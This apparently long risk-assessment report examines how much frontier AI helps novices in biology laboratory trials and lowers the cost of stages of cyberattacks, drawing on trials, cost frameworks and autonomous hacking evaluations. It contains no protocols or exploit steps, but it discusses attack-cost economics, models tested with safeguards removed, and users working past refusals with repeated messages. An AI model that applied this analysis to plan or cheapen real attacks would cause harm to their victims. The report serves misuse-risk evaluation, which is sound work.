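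In one of the eight sets, a long virology problem, AI gave no advantage. The group without it scored 58% and the group with it 53%. The researchers had given every participant the paper the problem was based on, and they suspect this removed most of AI's benefit. If they are right, much of the uplift in the other sets came from finding the right information, and it would have been smaller against a comparison group with better sources. However, the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, which may also have affected the result.

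Nearly 90% of the AI users gave no indication of trouble with the models' safeguards. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it includes users who didn't mention the safeguards at all, and the models had 2025 safeguards.

### From the computer to the laboratory

Even a perfect score on such problems does not show that someone can do the physical work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argued that companies' evaluations did not measure the physical bottlenecks that make sceptics doubt the risk of AI-assisted weapons, and that answering the sceptics would probably require studies of people doing physical tasks.

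In one of the first such studies, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein over about three days. Five had only the internet, and five had both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that one person in the internet-only group and three in the AI group succeeded at the first attempt. The uplift ratio is 3, but if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

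Everyone who failed could try again. After the retries, by the paper's count of individual successes, two people had succeeded without AI and four with it, which lowers the ratio from 3 to 2. (The paper's summary gives three successes without AI, which would make the ratio 1.3.) By the first count, each group gained one success, which doubled the total without AI but raised the total with AI by only a third. A single figure for uplift therefore means little unless readers know how many attempts people were allowed.

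The researchers also helped participants who got stuck. This was sensible in a pilot that aimed to find out where people fail, but it makes the success rates a poor guide to what anyone could do alone. The researchers also thought the task was too easy to show clear differences between the groups. Watching the participants was still useful. For example, the researchers saw that an earlier AI model with video and sound kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none.

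### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial published so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly gave 77 of 153 novices access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices and on the network. Everyone first took four hours of training in using AI, then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

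The work modelled the creation of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The work also included a warm-up exercise in measuring small amounts of liquid and a separate task in measuring genetic material. Participants got a goal for each task but no method. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and could try again as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

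Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The researchers had named this in advance as the main outcome. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a group with AI would do at least this well about 76% of the time.

The other measures point in a different direction.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
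| All three core tasks completed | 5.2% | 6.6% | No detectable help with the whole sequence |
| Cells grown successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | Probable help with this task |
| DNA assembled successfully | 16% | 18% | No detectable help |
| Virus produced | 18% | 12% | Possible help, but too few successes to tell |
| Time until success at growing cells | About six days sooner | – | AI saves time |
| Steps at which the group was ahead | 21 of 22 | 1 of 22 | AI gets people further, even if they don't finish |
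| Success at a typical task, all results pooled | 1.42 times as likely | – | Modest help is likely and very large help unlikely |

An assessor could correctly cite this trial as showing either no measurable uplift in whether novices can finish (first row) or a time saving of most of a week (fifth row), depending on which outcome they cared about.

The result for growing cells just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a significant difference. Excluding dropouts can distort a trial if AI affects who stays, but 64 people stayed in each group. People with AI also needed fewer attempts.

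The six-day lead is the difference between the groups' average waiting times, with people who never succeeded counted as still waiting at the end. Part of the lead therefore comes from more people succeeding, and someone who would have succeeded anyway may have saved less than six days. The trial found no significant time saving on the other tasks.

The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps (16 of 17 in Active Site's own summary) is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were separate tests. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead. Under a model that allows for this, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

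### What the trial can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could change the result. With two more successes, the AI group's rate would have been 7.8%, and the study would have reported a small improvement.

The uplift ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, that interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of between just under 2% and about 17%. The data are consistent with AI hindering novices, having no effect, or more than doubling their chances of success.

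To get a clearer answer, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the core tasks by coincidence.) The interval includes 1, so it is possible that AI gave no uplift, but the model put the probability that AI helped at 85.5%. The trial gives no reason to prefer no uplift to the estimate of 1.42 as a best guess.

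To claim zero uplift, the researchers would have had to show, with an equivalence test, that any uplift fell below a stated limit. Both intervals exclude a fivefold improvement, so the trial is reassuring if only an improvement that large would matter. It does not settle whether there was a twofold improvement.

The trial was so imprecise because the tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the original plan's statistical standards, detecting a 1.42-fold improvement on a base rate of 6.6% would take about 1,600 people in each group, more than 20 times as many as each group had.

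In a survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. A trial author writes in an account published by METR that the result led several people to lower their estimates of risk somewhat. That was reasonable because the trial contradicted the forecast of 27% success with AI. The true figure was probably no higher than about 13%. The trial did not rule out the forecast that AI would multiply success by 2.25, which lies inside the trial's interval. The trial is therefore better evidence that absolute risk from novices was low in mid-2025 than that AI added nothing to that risk.

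How people used the models may partly explain the modest benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because people learning a manual technique need to see it. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Between weeks two and eight, AI users became less confident that the models were helping, while people without AI became more confident that the models would have helped them.

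Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so more prompting alone might not have changed much. But based on METR's account, trials like this one may understate real effects, because people take time to learn a new tool and outside developers take months to build useful products with it.

### What went wrong with the DNA

The AI group did slightly worse at only one task, assembling DNA. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked for the reason in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Their reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, appeared in November 2026.

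Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a suitable way to join them. They could do this entirely on a computer, so the task should have suited an AI model. The original analysis suggested that this step went well, because 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 people went on to succeed, which made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle.

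But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, including the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more had the right pieces but used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose last attempt could have worked.

The 12 successes are 16% of everyone in the AI group, 21% of the 56 people first thought to have chosen correctly, and 41% of the 29 who actually had. The 16% is the success rate of novices with AI on the whole task. The 41% is an estimate of the share who would complete the laboratory work if the advice were right. It is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

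Better advice might have raised the AI group's success rate from 0.85 to about 1.75 times the internet group's 18%. This rough estimate assumes that all 60 people would have started with the right pieces and method, and that 41% of them would have succeeded. The AI group would then have had about 25 successes instead of 12, a success rate of 32%. The estimate is optimistic, but it shows that errors in a computing step could have hidden a substantial benefit.

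The reanalysis covers only the AI group. People without AI may have made the same mistakes, or more of them, so it doesn't change the trial's estimate of uplift, only the explanation for the result. SecureBio's scientists had already argued that tacit knowledge is a weak barrier, and these numbers fit their argument. So does the fact that more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But hands-on work was still a serious obstacle, though not the only one, since 17 of the 29 people who had made the right choices failed despite having a well-equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts.

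### Why a 2025 result cannot stand for 2026

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who often don't know what to ask or which details to include. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study of written tests, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many questions were no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk.

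Neither finding shows how many novices would succeed in a laboratory with a 2026 model. Better advice removes one cause of failure, but people may then fail at the next step. Still, both findings suggest that uplift is now larger than in the trial, so 1.42 is probably too low for a current model.

The comparison group's result is the least dated part of the trial. People without AI have presumably not become much better at laboratory work since 2025, so 6.6% remains a useful estimate of how often novices succeed with the internet, a free laboratory and eight weeks. Experts disagreed widely about this rate before the trial. A new study would still need its own comparison group, because small differences in recruitment or equipment could matter, but its designers can now plan for a realistic rate.

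Trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. METR reports that this one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which companies launched four new frontier models. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers can repeat for every model. It acknowledges that this works only where a developer can tighten safeguards later. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do that, so trial results that arrived six months after release would be too late.

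### What a free laboratory leaves out

The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, and Hong and colleagues deliberately left out the work of setting one up and obtaining materials. The success rates therefore apply to people who already have a laboratory and materials. If only one in 20 would-be attackers could get them, the chance of success would fall by a factor of 20 both with and without AI. The uplift ratio would stay the same, but the marginal risk, which is the difference between the two chances, would also fall by a factor of 20.

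That assumes AI doesn't help with the missing steps. If AI raised the share of people who could set up a laboratory from 5% to 10% but didn't help with the work done there, the number of people who finish would double, but a trial that supplied the laboratory would find no uplift. If AI also made each person's laboratory work 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the number who finish would rise by a factor of 2 × 1.42, or 2.84, but the trial could estimate only the factor of 1.42.

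In the trial, people with AI grew cells in fewer attempts, but this saved them no money because the materials were free. An attacker has to pay for every attempt, and might attract attention by buying more supplies. Needing fewer attempts could therefore help an attacker more than a higher final success rate would.

Participants in the trial didn't have to hide their work. They came to a supervised laboratory five days a week and were paid by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. Five in six attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. By contrast, Righetti estimates that only about a third of would-be attackers willing to spend a month would last three months. AI might keep more of them going by getting them started sooner, and the AI group did begin more of the tasks. But the trial couldn't measure whether AI helps people persist, because it paid participants to stay.

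Other rules made the work harder than it would be outside the study. Participants could not email anyone, post questions on a forum or study the subject at home. Outside the study, many people who wanted to learn laboratory skills could take a class. These rules probably lowered success in both groups, and they may have made AI look more useful because it was the only thing participants could ask.

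The tasks were also easier in some ways than making a real biological weapon. The virus was simpler to produce than influenza, the DNA assembly was simpler than usual, and nobody had to use the product of one task in the next. Together, the omissions suggest that a real novice's chance of success in 2025 was well below 5%. The true uplift ratio could have been higher or lower than the measured one, because AI may help more with some of the missing steps and less with others.

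### Is internet search still the alternative?

In 2024, a comparison group with only a search engine resembled the general public, but by mid-2025 researchers had to take steps to keep such a group from using AI. Zhang and colleagues had participants avoid AI summaries in their search results, and Hong and colleagues installed blocks on every device. Four of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' internet group still admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

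Internet search without AI is now a pre-AI baseline, so comparing against it measures how much AI as a whole has helped novices, but not what one more model adds. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card also uses a pre-AI baseline, the tools of 2023, but its protocol trial included a group that used Opus 4.6 as well. Critical failures fell from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, which is the trial's estimate of what the new model added for people who already had the old one.

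None of these trials had a comparison group using the best open-weight model, the firmest baseline for a release decision.

The AI side of the comparison has a similar problem. Most of the recent trials tested models with some or all of their safeguards removed, so they measured what an attacker would gain by defeating the safeguards, which can differ from what a member of the public gets. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and blocks tasks in high-risk areas such as biology, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the public version's biology blocks by about 85% that August but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. A trial of the unguarded model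 would overstate what the public version adds, unless the safeguards are easy to bypass.

A trial with four groups could separate these effects. The success rates here are invented.

| Group | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 7% |
| Internet and the best open-weight model | 15% |
| Internet and the new model with safeguards | 15% |
| Internet and the new model without safeguards | 20% |

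AI as a whole has added 13 percentage points to the success rate. The new model adds five if its safeguards fail and nothing if they hold. A trial comparing only the first and last groups would show a 13-point increase, and readers might attribute the whole increase to the new model.

According to METR, adding another model to a trial is straightforward once participants have been recruited, because most of the costs are fixed. Finding enough participants is harder. Splitting 153 people into four groups would put about 38 in each, and at 2025 success rates, two or three people per group would complete the core tasks. A trial of that size would have to rely on measures that provide more data, such as progress through the steps or the time taken to grow cells.

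## Cyberattacks: the cost of each stage of an attack

Biology trials mostly test whether a novice can succeed at all. Cyberattacks already succeed every day without AI, and a beginner can rent one as a service. Cybersecurity researchers therefore more often use a fixed-goal measure of how much cheaper, faster or easier to repeat AI makes an existing attack, compared with a human expert or ordinary hacking tools.

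Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) works this approach out in detail. It argues that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could sharply lower the cost of the stages that used to restrict complex attacks to well-resourced groups. For example, finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months.

### What an attack consists of

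The framework divides an attack into seven stages.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it took at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns about the target's staff, systems and weak points | 19% | 7 of 13 |
| Weaponization | Builds or adapts the malicious program | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Delivery | Gets the program to the target, for example by email | 8% | 4 of 13 |
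| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to make it run | 10% | 4 of 13 |
| Installation | Makes sure that access lasts | 3% | 2 of 13 |
| Command and control | Sends it orders and gets data back | 6% | 3 of 13 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies on or destroys whatever the attack was for | 18% | 5 of 13 |

For 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax data breach, ten security experts at Google estimated how many days a colleague of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. DeepMind's researchers then converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. The weaponization stage cost about $207,000 on average, or some five months of one expert's time.

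A single attack can greatly change the dollar averages. The last stage averages $525,000, but only $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Each stage's share of the total cost is steadier, and would stay about the same for criminals who earn a tenth of a Google salary, as long as nearly all the cost is labour. The shares would probably change for a beginner, who might spend most of the time on a stage that an expert finishes in a day.

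### From a basket of attacks to a cost score

The first of the framework's four steps is to choose a "basket" of typical attacks. DeepMind examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past breaches, and chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malicious software and floods of traffic that knock a website offline. It favoured attacks that are common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. Favouring attacks that are likely to benefit from AI makes sense for deciding which attacks to defend against, but the basket would overstate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

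The second step is to look for bottlenecks, which DeepMind defines as stages that account for at least 10% of an attack's total cost. An attack can have several such stages, and none of them necessarily limits how many attacks take place. "Costly stage" is therefore a better name, and this report uses "bottleneck" only in the narrower sense introduced earlier.

In the third step, researchers test the AI on tasks from the costly stages and record four things:

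- how long the AI takes, compared with a person using ordinary tools
- how often it succeeds
- how much knowledge its user still needs
- how easily it can repeat the task against other targets

The fourth step combines these measurements into a "cost differential score", which is higher the more the AI could lower an attacker's costs. Any one measurement can be misleading by itself. Suppose an expert takes ten days to attempt a task and succeeds 80% of the time, while an AI system takes one day and succeeds 20% of the time. The AI takes 90% less time per attempt but succeeds only a quarter as often. One success takes an average of 12.5 days of the expert's work or five days of the AI's, so the AI saves 60% of the time. This calculation assumes that a failed attempt does no harm to the attacker, which is false if it alerts the victim.

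Rodriguez and colleagues tried the framework on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now long out of date. It solved 11 of 50 challenges, including four of the eight easy ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was highest for staying hidden (40%) and lowest for exploiting flaws (about 6%). This first test was a fixed-budget one, since the model could issue 30 commands per challenge and the researchers recorded how often it succeeded. They published success rates and a chart of where savings looked possible, but no dollar figure for those savings.

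### What a cheaper stage does to the total

With a price for each stage, the effect of an AI system on the whole attack is simple to calculate:

saving on the whole attack = the stage's share of the cost × the saving at that stage

If a stage makes up 30% of the cost of an attack and AI cuts the cost of that stage by 90%, the whole attack becomes 27% cheaper. Even if AI made the stage free, the attack would be only 30% cheaper. With DeepMind's averages, a 90% cut in the cost of weaponization saves 32% of the total, while the same cut in installation saves 3%. An assessor who reported only "a 90% cut in the cost of one stage" would make the two sound equally serious. To halve the cost of an average attack, AI would have to cut the costs of both weaponization and reconnaissance by about 90%.

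Each stage's share of the cost also depends on where the assessor thinks an attack ends. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* describes DeepMind's work as far more detailed than its own, but notes that it leaves out "softer" skills such as money laundering. If laundering and other work after the theft made up a fifth of a criminal's total costs, weaponization's share would fall from 36% to 29%, and cutting the cost of weaponization by 90% would reduce the total by 26% instead of 32%.

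### The step that sets the pace

A lower total cost doesn't necessarily mean more attacks. Golden Gate Institute asks why criminals who carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week don't carry out 2,000. The limit could be a *rate-limiting step*, one that gets much harder the more often attackers do it, as when they run out of vulnerable companies. Or it could be a *thermostatic effect*, a reaction to the attacks themselves, such as a police crackdown or warier victims.

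A shortage of skill limits the hypothetical gang in this example. Each attack takes 100 hours of work, including 30 hours to write the malicious program. The gang's 24 ordinary members can do all of this work except the five hours spent moving through the victim's network, which only one specialist can do. Everybody works 40 hours a week, so the specialist has time for eight attacks a week.

| What the AI does | Fall in total hours per attack | Attacks per week |
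|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 8 |
| Cuts the 30 hours of programming by 90% | 27% | 8 |
| Halves the specialist's five hours | 2.5% | 10 |
| Both | 29.5% | 14 |

The large saving produces no extra attacks, because the specialist is still fully booked. The gang makes more money, since it now needs 14 ordinary members instead of 19 for the same eight attacks. The small saving produces two extra attacks a week. It would produce eight if the ordinary members did not run out of time and become the new bottleneck. Once they do, the saving on programming can also lead to more attacks. An assessor who ranked the two improvements by the size of the saving would wrongly put the large one first.

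Cheaper attacks could still draw in new gangs, which this example ignores. But each new gang would need a specialist too.

Golden Gate Institute concludes that AI will significantly increase a type of attack only if it helps with every rate-limiting step, there is no thermostatic effect, and it helps attackers more than defenders. The institute applies this test to two ways of knocking a website offline. Crude floods of traffic depend on a supply of hijacked computers and profitable, unprotected victims. AI does little to increase either, so the institute expects marginal growth at most. Subtler attacks imitate real visitors, and the attacker has to tailor them to each site. AI can do the tailoring, so the institute expects these attacks to increase.

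According to the paper, the number of targets may limit scams aimed at a few wealthy people, however good the AI becomes. Where attackers can choose among many victims, the paper predicts that scams requiring a long conversation will become more common until people get harder to fool. Fraudsters on criminal forums already complain that people are getting harder to fool.

The reasoning has held up better than the forecasts. The analysis suggested that an AI might need the general abilities of a human expert before it could move through a victim's network by itself. Evaluations in 2026 suggest that commercial models can already do so, at least when nobody is defending the network. Applying the test also requires knowing what limits attacks today, which DeepMind's survey of costs can't show. Records of how criminals spend their time would help more, but there are few such sources. One is the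 forum research that found administration and cashing out to be obstacles.

### Nothing new, and much cheaper

DeepMind's framework separates capability uplift (new abilities) from throughput uplift (more speed and scale). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* quantifies throughput uplift as *volume uplift*, which is attackers times attempts with AI, divided by the same product without it. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, a summary for general readers, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) said that models at the time were unlikely to give attackers "breakthrough capabilities". According to the framework, those models mainly added speed and scale.

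Both findings can be true. Suppose AI lowers the price of a well-known attack from $50,000 to $10,000 and makes nothing new possible. A gang with $500,000 can now afford 50 attacks instead of 10. A spy agency that wants to get into five particular companies still attacks five, and saves $200,000. Someone with $20,000, who couldn't afford even one attack before, can now afford two. So the same model enables no new kind of attack, lets the gang carry out five times as many attacks, and gives the person with $20,000 an ability they never had, which is capability uplift.

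Anthropic gave its maximum risk score of 100 to an espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025. The campaign stood out because the attackers had built software around the model that let it link the stages of an attack by itself. The number of techniques was not unusual, so an assessor who counted techniques would have missed the danger.

Company policies focus more on beginners and automation than on cheaper attacks by experts. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared its members' danger thresholds and found that most include two tests: whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a whole attack without human help. The frameworks generally don't address what highly skilled groups might gain, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. One exception is Microsoft's "Critical" level,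 which covers help for a "well-resourced and expert actor" against hardened targets.

OpenAI's levels come closest to distinguishing between making existing attacks cheaper and making new ones possible. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating either whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of important flaws. One way to reach "Critical" is to devise and carry out a new strategy against a hardened target, given only a general goal. A model that only made a skilled gang's attacks five times cheaper might reach neither level.

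### Beginners with AI help

Some researchers have run cyber trials with the same design as the biology ones. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied "script kiddies", low-skilled attackers who rely on other people's programs. They built eight tasks that such a person might realistically attempt, and experts checked that each step was feasible. Then 38 novices made 101 attempts, some with code written by mid-2025 AI models and some with only the internet.

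The novices with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those without it (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better on seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which compared results task by task, estimated a 59% chance that a random participant with the code would outdo a random one without it, where 50% means no difference. This result was not statistically significant (interval 46% to 72%). Che and colleagues think eight tasks were too few.

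The risk added by an extra step is hard to estimate. If that step was the bottleneck, completing it could turn a failed attack into a successful one, but if two more hard steps followed, it might change nothing. The average doesn't show which case applies. Che and colleagues also report that weaker participants closed 47% of the gap to the best ones. Part of this may be chance, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time, with or without help.

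*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that recorded both completion and speed. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges, and half of them could use leading chatbots. The challenges formed three complete attacks of increasing difficulty. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI.

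| | Novices | People with technical skills |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in completion of the easiest attack | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Hardly any of the trial's results for complete attacks were statistically significant, and the differences in speed were not significant either. The speed figures also leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have given up, their long times would make the time saved by AI look smaller than it was.

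Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, since the AI seems to have given people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. Safeguards slowed people down. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those refused needed three or more further messages. Because the trial tested models with safeguards, an attacker using a model without them might have gained more.

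### The same challenges without the person

RAND published these results in May 2026 and superseded them in June. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved each one in under an hour from simple instructions that showed no real knowledge of hacking. A person had to step in only when a process got stuck. Model use for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total.

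The human participants had eight hours, which would cost about $280 at the wage of about $35 an hour that Heiding and colleagues used for American scammers. They almost always failed the harder challenges. The agent did the whole set for less than a tenth of the $280. The models were newer, but the test had also changed. A trial of people using a chatbot measures how much advice helps a person who still does the work, whereas an agent does the work itself, so the person's skill hardly matters. Sperisen and colleagues say the person still needs to be able to install the program, and a chatbot can help with that.

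The RAND team gives the lack of defenders in challenges like these as one reason to move on to harder tests. The International AI Safety Report 2026 still concluded that fully "autonomous attacks remain limited", according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. It said AI systems lost track of what they were doing and could not recover from simple errors.

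Results from the UK's AI Security Institute show that that judgement quickly went out of date. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which had a way in that the institute had planted. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no planted way in. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median time and cost of model use.

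| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs solved | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

These numbers support several descriptions of GPT-6.2 Astra. It can do something that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, could not. It has the same success rate as GPT-6 Astra, because neither model ever failed, but it is 61% cheaper and almost three times as fast. The best run, which made the headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50.

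The saving of $261 per break-in hardly changes the cost of a whole attack, because the break-in already costs so little. Suppose everything else, from choosing the victim to laundering the money, costs $20,000, and a human expert would charge $50,000 for the break-in. Replacing the expert with GPT-6 Astra lowers the total by 71%, from $70,000 to $20,429. Switching to GPT-6.2 Astra then lowers the cost of the break-in by a further 61%, but the total by only 1.3%.

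The time saved could matter much more than the money. If a company's security team takes 24 hours to notice an intruder and shut them out, a typical GPT-6 Astra run would be too slow, while a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run would finish with hours to spare. An assessor who recorded only money would call the newer model a trivial addition to the risk, even though its speed might decide whether the attack succeeds.

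Nobody has published how long human experts would need for Zero Energy. Some reports compared the five hours the model took to pass the test with the institute's five months, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute spent those months building the test. At DeepMind's figure of $500,000 a year, or about $250 an hour, the median cost of $168 would pay an expert for roughly 40 minutes. An expert would have to break into the network in that time to match the model on cost, which seems very unlikely.

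The test also left out things that would raise an attacker's costs. No security team was watching, so the test couldn't show whether the models would avoid detection. DeepMind had complained in 2025 that tests neglected this part of an attack. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. But the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be able to do more than this network required.

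OpenAI's safeguards were also switched off. According to Thesis9, the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has tighter limits on risky cyber requests, and OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security professionals. The $168 is therefore the cost for someone who already has the model without its safeguards. A criminal would have to add the cost of getting that access, or use the best open-weight model instead.

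OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity in its system card, and the institute says its results support that rating. Besides running known attacks at low cost, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says this progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The 2025 conclusion that AI offered attackers speed and scale but no breakthroughs no longer holds for the leading models.

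### What is the right comparison for a discovery?

Estimating the cost of each stage works best when someone has already carried out the attack and an expert can say what it took, and is harder to apply to a new discovery. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a discovery from July 2026 involving HAWK, a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 of model use.

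The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the estimated number of steps needed to break a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery put no one's data at risk.

We can't work out how much time the AI saved by comparing its 60 hours with the two-year review of HAWK. That comparison makes the model almost 300 times as fast, but it assumes the reviewers worked day and night, and nobody has added up their actual hours. They were also checking a design, and the time spent on a check that misses a flaw doesn't measure the time needed to find it.

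Another comparison is with an expert's fee. At $250 an hour, $100,000 pays for 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. (Anthropic's own researcher spent about a week on the project, which would add $10,000.) The saving depends on how likely an expert would be to find the attack in ten weeks. If that chance is *q*, and the AI's chance of success for the same money is *p*, then:

saving per discovery = 1 − *q* / *p*

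| Expert's chance of finding it (*q*) | Saving if the AI always succeeds | Saving if the AI succeeds one time in three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | None: the AI costs 50% more |
| 10% | 90% | 70% |
| 1% | 99% | 97% |

Neither chance is known. The two years of review suggest that *q* was low, but the attack may have been missed only because few people looked hard. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary, says that too few people have studied such problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. It also notes that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. A specialist paid to work on the problem for ten weeks might therefore have had a fair chance of finding the attack. As for *p*, a company naturally publishes its best results, and one success doesn't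 show how many similar projects would fail. Anthropic also reports practical attacks on weakened versions of two ciphers, but fairly limited improvements on three other algorithms.

A third view is that no price comparison applies, because nobody could buy this attack at any price before July 2026, which makes it capability uplift for everyone. It was certainly capability uplift for the person running the model, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. A specialist might call it throughput uplift, since the AI did a lot of ordinary expert work quickly. The best baseline for decisions about guarding the model is probably the specialist with ten weeks, because a wealthy attacker could hire one. When someone is deciding whether to trust a new standard, the price matters less than the fact that reviewers had missed the flaw for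 two years.

Anthropic's other main result that day shows that making one stage of an attack much faster can leave the risk unchanged. For another $100,000 or so, the model found a way to speed up the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack remains impossible in practice because the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, a step the model did not make any easier.

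The model worked on the AES attack for a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. At $250 an hour, their time would cost about $80,000, almost as much as running the model. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* calls verification the new bottleneck, because AI models are even better at producing results that merely look right than at producing correct ones.

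Criminals would rarely face that cost of checking. The attack on HAWK was easy to check by running it for a few hours on a weakened version, which the designers had published as a challenge, and seeing whether it recovered the key. Any attack practical enough to be worth using can be tested in the same way. Criminals only need to know whether an attack works, so expensive checking slows them much less than it slows researchers, who need to know whether a theoretical result is true.

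## Persuasion: the price and reach of changing minds

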